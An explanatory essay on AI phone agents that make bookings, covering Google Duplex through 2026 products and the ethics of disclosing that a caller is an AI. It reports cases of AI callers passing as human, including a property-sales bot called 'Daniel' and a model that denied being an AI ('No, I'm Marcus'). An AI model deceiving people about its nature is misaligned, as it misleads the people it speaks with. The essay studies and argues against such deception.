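# Privacy and bot disclosure for AI agents that make calls and bookings

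## From Google Duplex to today's calling agents

An AI calling agent is a computer system that phones a business on someone's behalf, talks with whoever answers, and reports the result, such as a table booked for Friday or a lower internet bill. Google gave the first famous demonstration of one, Duplex, in May 2018. By December 2026, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI all offered calling to the public in the United States, and Google had made its main version free. Many of these agents can also book and buy on websites, but on the phone they often talk to a person, who may not know that the caller is an AI.

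### The parties to a call

Suppose Ruth asks an app to book dinner for four at 7:30 on Friday and mentions that one guest uses a wheelchair. The AI system behind the app looks up the restaurant's number, calls it, and speaks in a synthetic voice to Tom, a busy waiter. Tom asks for a name and contact number, offers 7:45 instead, and writes down the booking. Within minutes, the confirmation is in Ruth's calendar.

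Ruth is the user, the system that acts for her is the agent, and the job she has given it is an errand. The company that runs the agent wrote its opening line and may record the call and keep the recording. The restaurant is the business, and Tom is the person who answers. Tom is in an odd position because he only picked up the phone, while Ruth chose to use an AI, the company chose to build it, and the restaurant's owner can at least set a policy.

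This call, like nearly every other errand, raises two questions. The first is whether the agent must tell Tom that it is an AI. Telling him is called AI disclosure, which is proactive if the agent does it at the start, before Tom asks, and reactive if the agent does it only in answer to his question. The second is which facts about Ruth the agent may pass on. It has to mention the wheelchair, or the table may be useless, and it probably has to give her phone number. But an agent with access to Ruth's calendar may also have the information that the dinner follows a hospital appointment, and Tom might well ask, to be friendly, whether it is a special occasion.

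An agent could disclose that it is a bot and still reveal private information, such as a user's hospital visit, or it could protect the user's privacy while passing for human.

### The Duplex demonstration

On 8 May 2018, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, played recordings of Duplex phoning a hair salon and a restaurant at I/O, the company's annual developer conference. The voice hesitated and said "um" in the right places. The employees on the recordings were real, and Meyer (2018) noted in *Google Should Have Thought About Duplex's Ethical Issues Before Showing It Off* that they apparently did not know they were talking to a machine.

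Google presented Duplex as a courtesy to the people on the phone. Leviathan (2018), in *Google Duplex*, described the problem as stilted automated phone lines that mishear simple words and make callers adjust to them. Duplex, which handled only specific tasks such as scheduling certain kinds of appointment, would adjust to people instead, so that they could speak as they would to another person. Its "ums" served the same purpose, and a "hmm" also filled the silence while the system worked out its next sentence. Google stressed these noises, which linguists call disfluencies, when it announced the service, according to Privacy International's *Google's AI voice calling assistant raises controversy*.

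Critics objected to Duplex's filler sounds. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, whom Meyer quotes, accused Google of "adding 'ummm' and 'aaah' to deceive the human on the other end" and found it horrifying that the room had cheered. Her complaint has two parts: Duplex never said it was a bot, and Google had given it sounds that made listeners more likely to keep assuming it was human. A company can fix the first problem with one sentence at the start of the call and still leave the sounds in.

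Other, quieter objections mostly concerned the privacy of the person who answers. Duplex had to process that person's replies on Google's servers. Privacy International pointed out that this seemed to break the law in places where recording a call requires both parties' consent, and that a receptionist had no clear way to learn whether Google was keeping the data or for how long. The group also worried about how such systems would affect service workers and their employers once no human link remained between customer and supplier.

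Google responded on 10 May, two days after the demonstration, that it was "designing this feature with disclosure built-in" and had shown only an early demo at I/O. Meyer welcomed the promise but was troubled that nobody at Google had thought to demonstrate disclosure alongside the voice. A few weeks later, Nick Fox, then vice-president of product and design for Google's Assistant, more or less conceded this, telling reporters, "I think at I/O we told part of a story." The company had discussed transparency internally but had not shown how it would put it into practice.

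### The opening line

After promising that Duplex would disclose what it was, Google went through several wordings. In June 2018 it posted a sample call on YouTube in which the voice introduced itself as the Google Assistant, calling for a client, and added, "This automated call will be recorded." Lee (2018), in *Google's human-like speaking AI will soon start booking restaurant, hair salon reservations*, reported that at a press event in a Mountain View restaurant soon afterwards, Duplex generally opened by giving the purpose of the call and then saying, "I'm Google's automated booking service, so I'll need to record this call." Both versions contain the word "automated" and combine the disclosure with the notice about recording.

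The version of Duplex shown at the same event followed an early rule about what an agent may reveal. It could pass on only what the user had told the Assistant for the booking, which was the number of guests, the date and time, and the user's name. It could not answer unrelated questions, and it could not give out other details, such as an email address, without the user's permission. The rule was strict but easy to keep, because the system could do little else. When a reporter playing the restaurant said that 2 July was full and asked whether the party could come the next day, Duplex could not handle the question and passed the call to a human operator. Scott Huffman, the Assistant's head of engineering, said that Google was "very, very, very far" from a program that could hold a general conversation by phone.

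In November 2018, Google released Duplex to a small number of Pixel phone owners. The technology site VentureBeat used it to book a table at Cafe Prague in San Francisco and filmed the call. The caller said it wanted to make a reservation for a client and added, "I'm calling from Google, so the call may be recorded." BGR's *Google Duplex Phone Calls Aren't Doing A Good Job*, drawing on an article in The Verge, reported that no other disclosure followed. Google had kept the recording notice it used that summer but dropped the word "automated." A waiter who hears that someone is calling "from Google" will most likely assume the caller is a Google employee.

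In response, a Google spokesman told BGR that the automated system made some of the early calls and human operators made others, which Google was using to establish a baseline. Automated calls would announce at the start that they were automated, while operators would mention only the recording. If that is right, the smooth voice at Cafe Prague probably belonged to a person, and journalists who knew Duplex well had mistaken a human for an undisclosed AI. That may make the episode, usually told as a broken promise, better evidence of how little anyone can conclude from a missing disclosure once AI callers sound human. The person who answers can take silence as a sign of a human caller only if every AI caller reliably discloses that it is one.

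In May 2019 Google told The New York Times that human callers started about a quarter of Duplex calls, and that a human stepped in during about 15 per cent of the calls the automated system started. The system therefore handled a little under two-thirds of calls from beginning to end. In the other third or so, someone in a call centre knew the user's name and plans for the evening, which a user who thought she was dealing only with software would have no reason to expect.

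### Calling becomes an ordinary feature

In 2024, Google introduced a tool that waits on hold for the user until a human representative comes on the line. In July 2025, seven years after demonstrating Duplex at I/O, it added outgoing calls to Search. *Google rolls out AI-powered business calling feature* described a release to all Search users in the United States, with higher limits for paying subscribers. The agent calls local service businesses, asks the user's questions, and sends back the answers. Robby Stein, a vice-president of product for Search, said the agent would introduce itself as an AI from Google seeking information for a customer. Business owners can opt out of the calls through their Google business profile.

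In September 2026 Google gave Pixel 11 owners a version of its calling agent that can place orders, book appointments and tables, check stock, navigate automated menus and wait on hold, rather than only ask questions. Google called the feature an early experiment at the time, according to TechSpot's *Google's Gemini can now call businesses for you*. Gemini, the company's AI model and assistant, identifies itself as an AI when it calls, and the user can read a live transcript and take over at any point. The calls come from the user's own phone number. By mid-November the feature had reached the older Pixel 10, and Google was looking into letting Gemini call users' friends and family as well.

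Meta began testing calls for its Muse assistant that same September and released them to paying subscribers in the United States on 12 November, at $20 a month or more. *Meta's Muse can now make calls on your behalf* (Bell, 2026) lists appointments, reservations and waiting on hold among its tasks, and *Meta brings Pixel-like Call for Me features to Muse for $20/month* (Keverenge, 2026) adds calls to insurers and cable companies. Neither article gives Muse's opening words on a call. During the test, businesses began hanging up when they realised they were talking to an AI, and Meta tried using human contractors instead for a while. Its earlier assistant, Facebook M, also turned out to rely on people, according to TechSpot.

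The largest release came on 17 November, when *Put Gemini to work for you* (Woodward, 2026) announced that Tasks, the mode in which Gemini carries out errands, was now free in six countries, with the newer features starting in the United States. Tasks began in May as a product for subscribers called Gemini Spark (Steele, 2026, *Gemini can now handle task requests for free, including calls to businesses*), and users can now also give it tasks by text message or email. It can call businesses in every American state except Indiana, Louisiana, Minnesota, Montana and Nebraska, according to Rijo (2026) in *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries*.

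Woodward, the Google vice-president responsible for the Gemini app, illustrated the feature with the example of servicing a family car. Asked for an early Friday appointment at one of the two nearest dealerships, Gemini found both on Google Maps, called them at the same time, waited on hold, booked a slot and added it to the calendar, all in under five minutes. It told the dealerships straight away that it was an AI, and businesses can opt out at any time, according to Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026). Since Gemini called two dealerships but booked only one appointment, it may well have wasted an employee's time at the other.

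The bigger change since 2018 is in how much personal information the agent can use. Duplex had a name, a date and a party size. According to Newsroom America, Gemini in Tasks draws on the user's emails, calendar, passwords, photos, files and payment cards. Google says Gemini will not give a business payment details or private account information unless the user says so. *Your Next Caller Might Be an AI on Hold. Don't Hang Up* (Rosenberg, 2026), a Chicago estate agent's advice to shopkeepers, repeats that rule from Google's post, along with Google's admission that its testing has not eliminated every mistake. The rule covers card numbers but leaves open whether Gemini may disclose a hospital appointment, which is neither a payment detail nor, on an ordinary reading, account information.

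### Grok Bot and its terms

Musk announced phone calling for Grok Bot, xAI's agent, on 25 October 2026, and the feature spread more widely in early November. *Grok Bot Can Now Make Phone Calls for You* (Hembree, 2026) recounts the demonstration that drew attention to it, in which the technology writer Peter Yang had the bot negotiate a Comcast internet bill. The bot spent about 25 minutes on the phone, turned down three attempts to sell extra services, used a rival's offer as leverage, and got Yang's approval before accepting the final terms. Yang reported saving nearly $500 a year, but is the only source for that figure. Privacy and disclosure matter more in a negotiation like this one, because the agent can benefit its user through what the other side does not know.

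Grok Bot's rules are also the easiest to examine because they are in a contract. Under the *Grok Bot Terms* of Cursor, the coding-tool company that Musk's SpaceX bought, every call is identified as coming from a virtual assistant acting on the customer's behalf, and the provider may record it. The customer may not alter or disable these disclosures. This protects the person who answers, because the customer has the most to gain from silence. However, the wording is weaker than it looks, because "virtual assistant" is also a common job title for people who do secretarial work remotely. A receptionist who hears it from a fluent voice could reasonably think the caller is human, as could one who heard "calling from Google" in 2018.

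The terms make the user the "caller of record" and place almost all other responsibilities on them. The user alone is responsible for complying with laws on robocalls, caller ID and recording, and for any commitments the bot makes, including ones the user neither intended nor anticipated. The terms prohibit marketing, mass calling, harassment and impersonation. They also allow calls only to people who have agreed to hear from the user, which is hard to reconcile with the errands people want done. For example, Comcast publishes a customer-service number, but the contract leaves subscribers to determine whether that means the company has agreed to hear from their bots. Customers also agree in advance to receive calls from other people's Grok Bots.

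Grok Bot first called from temporary numbers and gave the user a live transcript to follow, according to PYMNTS's *Grok Bot Calls Customer Service, but Humans Remain on the Hook* (2026). By 4 December, EconoTimes' *Grok Adds Approval-Based Calling for Verified U.S. Users* was describing a version in which users approve each call before it starts, can join or hang up at any time, and can have the call come from their own verified number. Using that number makes the call easier to trust, but a dental surgery that sees a patient's number will expect the patient to be calling, so the spoken disclosure matters more than it did when the number was unfamiliar.

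The main products, as their makers and the press described them at the start of December 2026, compare as follows.

| Product | Whom it may call | What it says at the start | What the user controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls from Google Search | Local service businesses in the US | That it is an AI from Google, asking for a customer | The request beforehand; the answers arrive afterwards |
| Gemini on Pixel 10 and 11 | US businesses | That it is an AI | Live transcript; can take over at any point |
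| Gemini Tasks | Businesses in the US, outside five states | That it is an AI | Permission before it gives out payment or private account details |
| Meta's Muse | US businesses | Keverenge gives no wording | Keverenge mentions no controls during the call |
| Grok Bot | US numbers: businesses, and individuals who have agreed | That it is a virtual assistant calling on the user's behalf | Approval of each call; live transcript; can join or hang up |

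Keverenge mentions that Anthropic's Claude can place calls through outside services such as AgentPhone, and that a start-up called Instinct sells calling as part of a concierge service.

Proactive disclosure, which Google promised under pressure in 2018, is now the stated practice of at least two of the three large companies. The controls in the last column all belong to the user, and the person who answers has fewer. Google lets a business opt out, but only the owner can make that choice, so Tom can't make it himself during a shift. Under the Cursor terms, the provider "may honor" an opt-out request but doesn't promise to. The live transcript shows the imbalance most clearly. It gives Ruth a written copy of what Tom is saying, line by line, so she can catch a mistake before it causes her any trouble.

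## When an AI caller's silence becomes deception

An agent that phones Tom's restaurant without mentioning that it is an AI has not lied. Whether it has deceived Tom is harder to say, and depends mostly on what he comes to believe and who led him to believe it.

### What deception requires

Deception, unlike lying, doesn't require a statement. On the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, a person deceives someone by intentionally causing them to believe something that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. A person can do this by wearing a wedding ring while single, by keeping quiet, or by saying something true. Philosophers call the last of these paltering, and one standard example is an academic who books a restaurant table as "Dr." so that the staff will expect a rich physician.

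Some philosophers define deception more broadly. Thomas Carson includes causing someone to persist in a false belief. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan also count omissions, so an adult who never corrects a child's belief in Santa Claus may be deceiving the child. Critics of the broadest definitions answer that preventing someone from learning a truth only keeps that person "in the dark". Not knowing the capital of Estonia, for example, is different from believing it is Riga.

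Tom, on the phone, is like the person who thinks it is Riga. He hears a fluent voice that says "um", takes it as evidence of a human caller, and concludes that he is talking to a person. *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying* quotes a version of the definition that fits his case, in which withholding information counts as deception if "the person not informed is misled into drawing a false conclusion". The company behind the agent also built the voice and placed the call. So even someone who rejects Chisholm and Feehan's category of deception by omission can treat a call that doesn't disclose the AI as ordinary deception, with the voice as the false evidence.

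On the traditional definition, deception also requires intention. It is debatable whether software has intentions, but the people who write its opening line do, and so does a user who tells it what to say. A company might reply that it chose a natural voice because people understand it more easily, and that any confusion about who was calling was a side effect. In that case, the call would be misleading but not deceptive. The reply is probably honest if the company would carry on as before even if everyone recognised the voice as an AI. But if the company keeps quiet because people hang up on AI callers, it needs Tom's mistake to get the booking, so the mistake is hard to call a side effect.

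### From disclosure to denial

Proactive disclosure keeps Tom from forming the false belief, while reactive disclosure lets it stand until he asks. *Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) defends reactive disclosure as a minimum for every conversational AI model, whatever the deploying company's instructions. The researchers don't ask for more because many people enjoy role-play with AI characters, and constant reminders would spoil it. That reason doesn't apply to Tom, who hasn't signed up for role-play. The researchers also concede that their rule can't help people who never think to ask, and a waiter taking a booking in the middle of dinner service probably won't. On a phone errand, reactive disclosure works best as a backup for someone who missed the disclosure at the start of the call.

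An AI agent that doesn't disclose what it is, and isn't asked, is simply silent. In *Lying and omissions*, the philosopher Don Fallis argues that silence can even amount to lying when listeners can reasonably take it as a communication. People may come to take an AI caller's silence this way. Once most AI callers disclose that they are AIs, one that doesn't will seem human, so its silence will be more deceptive than the same silence was in 2018.

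An agent can also mislead by using a human name, hesitating or making breathing sounds. In May 2026 an AI property-sales agent calling itself "Daniel" phoned an ABC Radio host in Brisbane, who took several minutes to realise that it was not a person, according to the ADM+S Centre's *AI cold-calling “real estate assistant” raises issues of consent, trust and transparency* (2026). In *Google's Duplex should come with a caveat, says artificial intelligence expert* (2018), Hussein Abbass, an AI researcher at UNSW Canberra, said that if Duplex used a human name to gain trust, "clearly there is an element of deception".

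Some of these cues are more suspect than others. Tom can at least tell from a "hmm" that the line hasn't gone dead. A name gives him something to call the caller, though "Gemini" would work as well as "Daniel". An audible breath is of no use to him and falsely suggests that the caller is human. A clear disclosure at the start makes all three cues much less misleading, but may not stop them misleading people entirely. The breathing still suggests a human for the rest of the call, and a colleague who takes the phone from Tom halfway through won't have heard the disclosure.

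Walsh (2015), in *Turing's Red Flag*, proposed a law that would require designers to make an autonomous system unlikely to be mistaken for anything else, and require the system to identify itself at the start of every interaction. An agent that identified itself but then made human-like breathing sounds would meet only the second requirement.

Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan would go further and use the voice itself as the disclosure. In *AIs and Robots Should Sound Robotic* (Schneier on Security, 2025), they ask companies to run all AI speech through a ring modulator, the effect used for the Daleks' voices in *Doctor Who*. It makes speech buzz by multiplying the signal by a steady low tone, for which they suggest a frequency between 30 and 80 hertz and a minimum strength of around 20 per cent. The listener could then recognise an AI from a single second of speech in any language, and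 Tom's colleague would need no second announcement. However, several readers who played the samples thought they sounded like a bad phone connection rather than a robot. One with slightly poor hearing found the strongest sample almost too garbled to understand, which would be a serious drawback in a noisy restaurant.

An AI agent is evasive if it gives no clear answer when someone asks whether it is human. Walsh once asked Siri, Apple's voice assistant, whether it was a computer, and it replied that it could "neither confirm nor deny my current existential status". The joke was harmless because almost nobody thought that Siri was human. If a calling agent gave Tom the same reply, he still wouldn't know whether he was talking to a person. Gausen and colleagues sort answers into explicit disclosure, ambiguous responses and non-disclosure, and they count an ambiguous response as a failure. An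 agent that answers Tom's question with "I'm Ruth's virtual assistant" would fail too, because human assistants use the same title. Evasion is in one way worse than silence, because Tom has shown by asking that he wants to know, and nobody can then claim that the matter seemed unimportant.

An AI caller that denies being an AI is lying by any definition, and a dinner booking is unlikely to justify the lie. In the same tests, a model playing a character said, "No, I'm Marcus—just a regular guy."

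### What a full disclosure contains

A full opening line tells the person who answers that the caller is an AI, whom it is calling for, which company runs it, and whether anyone is recording. An agent can say this in under twenty words: "Hello, I'm an AI run by Acme, calling for a customer named Ruth, and Acme is recording this call."

Knowing that the caller is an AI helps Tom decide how to speak and what to expect. Hearing that it is calling for a customer lets him know that this is a booking and not a sales pitch. The restaurant can use the company's name to complain or opt out. The recording notice keeps Tom's voice from being stored on a server without his knowledge. The customer's name is the only part an agent can sometimes leave out. If Ruth only wants the price of a haircut, the agent can just say it is calling "for a customer".

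The 2018 "calling from Google" line that BGR quoted falls short of this. It included the company's name and the recording notice but not whether the caller was an AI, which was the fact Tom was least likely to guess. The mention of "a client" made the caller seem even more likely to be human. The line would be a palter if an AI said it to create that impression, but it was simply true when one of Google's human operators said it.

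Google uses a fuller wording when it phones businesses for its own purposes, such as checking opening hours for Maps. A sample on Google's *Help protect against fraudulent calls and texts* says, "This is an automated service from Google, and this call is recorded", then gives the reason for recording. "Automated" is still a little weak, and "AI" is harder to misunderstand. Many people associate "automated" with menus and recorded messages, so a listener who then has a fluent conversation might think an operator has picked up.

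The timing of an AI agent's disclosure matters as much as its wording. If the agent waits until Tom has written down the booking to say that it is an AI, he learns this too late to act on it.

### The argument for a duty to disclose

The main argument has four premises:

1. People take a human-sounding caller for a human if it says nothing to the contrary.
2. Whether the caller is human matters to the person who answers.
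3. Someone who gives another person a false belief that matters, and knowingly leaves it in place, deceives that person.
4. Deceiving a stranger is wrong without a good reason, and ordinary errands don't supply one.

An agent on an ordinary errand should therefore disclose that it is an AI before the false belief that it is human can influence the person it calls.

Premise 1 may not stay true. If AI callers become common enough, people may assume any polite, fluent stranger on the phone is an AI, and silence will then mislead nobody. Walsh allows for this. His proposal is named after Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865, which required someone to walk ahead of every motor vehicle with a red flag. Parliament repealed the act in 1896. Walsh admits it restricted cars more than safety required, and that the railways profited from it. But he thinks the public had a right to a warning while the technology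 was new, and that society might likewise repeal a disclosure law once AI is normal.

The radio host's several minutes with "Daniel" suggest that point had not arrived by May 2026, although one anecdote can't show what most people assume. *Who are you?* (2026), a study of AI systems that imitate particular individuals, gives a reason to expect the change to be slow. In casual conversation, people tend to believe that others are who they claim to be, so an imitation that fools suspicious judges would probably pass more easily in daily life.

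At a middle stage, Tom thinks a caller is about as likely to be an AI as a human. He is unsure but holds no false belief, so an AI caller's silence leaves him uninformed without deceiving him. The argument from deception is much weaker here. If people eventually assumed that every caller was an AI, they would mistake human callers for AIs, and those callers would have to convince strangers that they were human. Reliable disclosure by AI callers would prevent this.

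A sceptic can object to premise 2 by saying that nobody cares who books a table. Tom needs a name, a time and a number of guests, and he gets them whether a person or an AI calls. Schneier and Raghavan think the difference matters because a person can be a friend, while an AI is at best a tool and at worst a means of manipulation. A reader of Schneier on Security replied that nobody makes friends with a customer-service representative either, and that the representative also follows an employer's agenda. This reply seems right about bookings, since Tom wasn't looking for a friend.

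The person who answers the call also has practical reasons to care whether the caller is an AI. If he knows it is, he may repeat the date, avoid a joke about the fish, and think twice before saying something about his manager that he wouldn't want in a transcript. Some businesses seem to care too, since they hung up on Meta's Muse. They may have been reacting to clumsy calls rather than to AI as such, but either way the caller's nature changed what they did. If a company hides that its caller is an AI because people would act differently if they knew, it can't credibly claim that nobody minds.

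The duty in premise 3 is to correct a false impression that the caller, or the company behind the caller, has created. The usual objection is that a human secretary who calls to book a table doesn't volunteer anything about herself either, and Tom doesn't feel cheated. But although he doesn't learn her age or salary, her silence doesn't mislead him. He assumes that she is human, and she is. If she imitated her employer's voice, she would have a false impression to correct too. Abbass took a similar view of Duplex. He noted that nobody on the recordings had asked it to identify itself, but still thought that it should have done so.

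For premise 4, a defender of silence needs to identify a benefit that disclosure would destroy. *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (2026) allows that a robot teacher or a therapeutic companion might need to seem somewhat human to work, provided that the user has given informed consent. It finds no such need in a scheduling assistant, which can be just as useful when it is open about being an AI. That is true when the listener cooperates, but it overlooks listeners who hang up when they learn the caller is an AI, and the strongest case against disclosure is based on them.

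### Consent, working time and trust

Some arguments for disclosure apply even if Tom is not deceived but merely unsure what he is talking to. Abbass argues from consent, since the human can decide whether to go on once the agent identifies itself. Abbass also thinks a company should collect a speaker's voice, including Tom's, only with the speaker's explicit agreement. But a waiter like Tom has little power to refuse even when he knows the caller is an AI, because he has to take the call if the owner wants the bookings. Walsh imagines a better version of disclosure, in which the listener hears that an AI is about to speak and can press 1 for a real person. Ruth's agent could offer something similar by putting her on the line.

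Another argument for disclosure is that it helps workers decide how much time to give a caller. A human who waits ten minutes on hold gives up ten minutes of her own time, which suggests that she wants the table. An agent gives up almost nothing by waiting, and it can call several restaurants at once about the same evening. If Tom knows the caller is an AI, he can keep his answers short or send it to the website. Some designers of early voice systems recommended a short tone at the start of a call for a similar reason. According to Speech Technology's *Google’s Duplex Lets a Bot Be Your Voice*, computers were poor at dialogue, and the tone gave people realistic expectations. The argument is weaker when the agent is good at its job, because a clear, patient AI may take up less of Tom's time than an indecisive human.

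The argument from trust concerns more than the single call. The philosopher Daniel Dennett compared AI systems that pass for human to forged money, calling them "counterfeit people", in an essay in *The Atlantic* that Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* quotes at length. He wanted laws against making them or "passing along" those made by others, and a watermark that phones and computers would detect, like the pattern that protects banknotes from copying. Even if people learned to spot the fakes, he wrote, "the cost of such deepfakes to human trust will be enormous".

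Dennett mainly feared for democracy, which a booking agent doesn't threaten, but his comparison with counterfeit money explains how a call that is harmless in itself can do harm. One forged note costs a shop little, but once customers know that forgeries are circulating, honest people's money comes under suspicion too. The ADM+S Centre warns that people may avoid calls or distrust legitimate ones, and that those whose speech differs from the norm could suffer most when listeners try to judge who is human. Someone with a stammer or a flat voice may be suspected of being a bot because other people's agents didn't disclose that they were.

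A moral duty to disclose does not have to become a legal one. Lamo and Calo (2019) open *Regulating Bot Speech* with Duplex but question a general rule that all bots must identify themselves. Such a rule would apply to artists whose work depends on the audience not knowing whether a machine wrote it. It could also expose anonymous people. If a politician accuses a hostile account of being a bot, the person behind it may be able to prove otherwise only by revealing who they are. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Cavalier Bot Regulation and the First Amendment's Threat Model* raises the same concerns but suggests that a law aimed at a precise problem can avoid them.

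Neither objection applies strongly to a restaurant booking. Lamo and Calo themselves think disclosure seems reasonable in commerce, where it is unlikely to spoil the speaker's message. Ruth's agent also doesn't need anonymity, since it is about to give her name. The problem of proof does apply to phone calls, though. If Tom suspects a human caller of being an AI, the caller has no easy way to prove him wrong.

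### Who pays for the hang-ups

The best argument for silence is that disclosure makes some errands fail, which hurts the people who most need an agent. Ruth can ring the restaurant herself if Tom hangs up on her software, but a user who is deaf, can't speak clearly or panics on the phone may not be able to. Such a user can't always book online either. When Google presented Duplex in 2018, Pichai said that 60 per cent of small businesses had no automated reservation system.

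Meta's internal tests give some idea of how much disclosure can lower an AI caller's success rate. According to TechSpot's *Meta's Muse AI used human contractors for some calls* (2026), handing Muse's calls to human agents raised the success rate to between 95 and 98 per cent, from a much lower rate for AI alone. People hanging up on the AI accounted for part of the gap, but the human agents were probably also better at negotiating and at handling surprises, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of disclosure alone.

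In *AI Agents Hit The Phones*, Loosemore (2026) asks whether a call from an agent might count as a "reasonable adjustment", the British term for a change a service must make so that disabled people can use it. If so, a clinic that hangs up on a disabled patient's agent may be wronging the patient, and the remedy is for the clinic to take the call. Loosemore also fears that people who don't need the adjustment will abuse the idea. In any case, the remedy is too slow for a patient who needs an appointment this week.

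One compromise is for the agent to say, "I'm an AI calling for someone who can't use the phone." Many people would stay on the line after hearing that. But it gives a stranger information about the user's health or disability, which the user may have wanted to keep private, and makes revealing it a condition of getting service. Disclosing the AI can therefore conflict with protecting the user's privacy, because the disclosure works better when it includes something about the user. The agent should at least let the user decide whether to share that information.

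Silence also protects these users less than it seems to, because a receptionist who finds out halfway through the call has more reason to hang up than one who knew from the start. If many agents keep quiet, receptionists will grow suspicious of any caller who sounds odd, including disabled people who phone for themselves. On balance, the argument supports an exception for a user who urgently needs something and has no other way to get it, though the agent would still be deceiving the receptionist, perhaps justifiably. The argument is a poor one for making silence the default, since most people who want to book a table can make the call themselves.

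### Hard cases

Suppose Maya has a speech disability and types her side of the call into a device that reads it aloud. Tom hears a synthetic voice, but Maya chooses the words, so he is right if he assumes the caller is human. She owes him no AI disclosure, though she can explain the voice if she wants to, in case he takes her for a bot. A rule that put Schneier and Raghavan's buzz on every synthetic voice would mislead Tom into thinking Maya is a bot, which is the reverse of what they intended.

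The case becomes less clear as the software does more. If Maya types "Fri, 4 people, window?" and an AI turns it into a polite sentence, she is still the speaker, like someone using an interpreter. If the AI answers Tom's questions by itself while she watches, it is acting as an agent and should disclose that it is an AI. In cases between these two, accurately describing what the software does is better than using either label. A reader of Schneier on Security proposed that an AI interpreter should say it is an AI translating for a human, and Maya's software could do something similar.

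If Ruth's agent speaks in a copy of her voice, little changes for Tom, who has never met her. But her dentist's receptionist, who has known her for years, will form a second false belief, that the caller is Ruth herself. If the agent also calls from Ruth's number, as some agents already can, the receptionist has both of the signs most people use to recognise each other on the phone. Ruth's consent to the copy doesn't prevent the deception, because the copy misleads the receptionist, not Ruth.

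In the experiments in *Who are you?*, close friends could detect the imitation by small oddities in how it talked, but a receptionist who hears Ruth twice a year has much less to compare it with. *Who are you?* concludes that real deployments should generally disclose the AI and obtain consent, with exceptions only for narrow, low-stakes situations. An agent with Ruth's voice should therefore say both that it is an AI and that the voice is a copy. A copied voice isn't deceptive when a person uses it to speak for herself, as when someone who lost her speech to illness types words for a copy of her old voice to say.

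Ruth might also order the agent to say that it is her. That would be a lie, and her authority over her own bookings doesn't entitle her to deceive Tom about who is calling. The agent can do nearly everything she wants without lying. For example, it can truthfully ask for "a table in the name of Ruth." Gausen and colleagues separate questions about being an AI from questions about a role, so a companion chatbot may answer yes to "Are you my girlfriend?" without denying that it is an AI. Even if "Are you Ruth?" is read as a question about a role, answering yes on the phone would deceive the receptionist, who, unlike the chatbot's user, doesn't know that the AI is playing one. If an insurer asks to speak to the account holder, the agent has to bring Ruth to the phone.

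If Ruth takes over halfway through the call, Tom will think he is still talking to the AI. This mistake can matter too, since people are ruder to machines and he may say something he would never say to a customer. Ruth should tell him that she has joined. Disclosure is even more important if Ruth starts the call and then hands it to the agent, because Tom has just been talking to a human and has good reason to believe he still is.

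Lamo and Calo remark in a footnote that human-bot hybrids seem especially hard to write rules for. They also imagine a bot that brings a human onto the call when someone challenges it. If the listener asks the human whether he is a robot, he can truthfully say no, and the listener will conclude that no robot was ever on the line. The true answer misleads because the speaker has changed, so a disclosure rule has to cover the whole call to catch this kind of deception.

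Meta's test of human callers put the user in Tom's position. *Meta Tests Muse AI Agent Calls That Are Actually Made By Humans* (Koebler, 2026) reports that an employee who tried the feature learned only afterwards that a person had made the call, and worried about information shared on the assumption that only an AI would handle it. The premises of the main argument apply with the roles reversed. Users of an AI agent expect software, they care who learns about a doctor's appointment, and Meta knew who was calling. A Meta executive admitted that using human operators without clear disclosure had been a mistake, and the company withdrew the feature for the time being.

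Tom may also ask "Are you a robot?" as a joke, because the caller is so polite. A human would laugh and carry on, so if the agent does the same, Tom will take it as a no. A sarcastic "Oh yes, I'm a robot" would be no better, although it is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a thief who uses the same trick when asked about some missing money, replying, "Yeah, right, of course I did." The agent can't reliably tell a joke from a real question. Taking a joke seriously only makes the call slightly awkward for a moment, which is much better than treating a real question as a joke and leaving Tom deceived after he has asked. So the agent should answer plainly every time: "Yes, I'm an AI, calling for Ruth."

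Finally, another AI may answer the restaurant's phone. On the traditional definition, only something that can have beliefs can be deceived, and whether an AI system has beliefs is an open question. Walsh still wanted his rule to cover this case. He argued that if you send a bot to negotiate for a car, you want it to know whether it is dealing with the dealer or the dealer's bot. He is concerned for the human behind each system, and Ruth and the restaurant's owner have the same interest in knowing. In practice the agent hardly needs a separate rule, because it can't tell from "Good evening, how can I help?" whether Tom or a machine has answered, so it has to introduce itself the same way to both.

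## How people respond to callers that say they are AI

Once Ruth's agent says that it is an AI, Tom may hang up. Researchers have measured how people react to this disclosure, but mostly on calls that companies make to customers, workers or job applicants. An errand call goes from a customer to a business and usually brings the business money. The results therefore apply only partly to a restaurant booking, some much better than others.

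### The 2019 experiments

The best-known figure comes from a sales-call experiment, *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019), which randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to a structured call from either a chatbot or a human worker offering a loan renewal. When the chatbot did not disclose that it was a bot, it sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When it disclosed this before the conversation, purchases fell by more than 79.7 per cent.

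Disclosure still reduced sales after the researchers accounted for hang-ups. Customers who stayed on the line were curt and rated the bot as less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although the same bot had matched the company's good salespeople. According to INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*, the researchers also varied whether customers heard the disclosure at the start or only later. Late disclosure reduced the loss in sales, but it did so by letting customers hear the whole pitch believing that a person was making it.

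A call offering a loan is very different from a call booking dinner. The loan customer didn't ask for the call and has to decide about his own money, whereas Tom's restaurant wants to fill its tables. An agent negotiating an internet bill is closer to the loan caller, because it wants something the listener would rather not give. The figure may also be out of date, because customers who had used AI before penalised the bot less, and far more people have used it now than in 2019.

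*Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) takes Duplex as its starting point but tests disclosure in a game. The researchers had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting in any one round but both do better if both keep cooperating. Half played with another person and half with a learning algorithm. The researchers told roughly half of each group the truth about their partner and the rest the opposite, so some people played with a human they thought was a bot.

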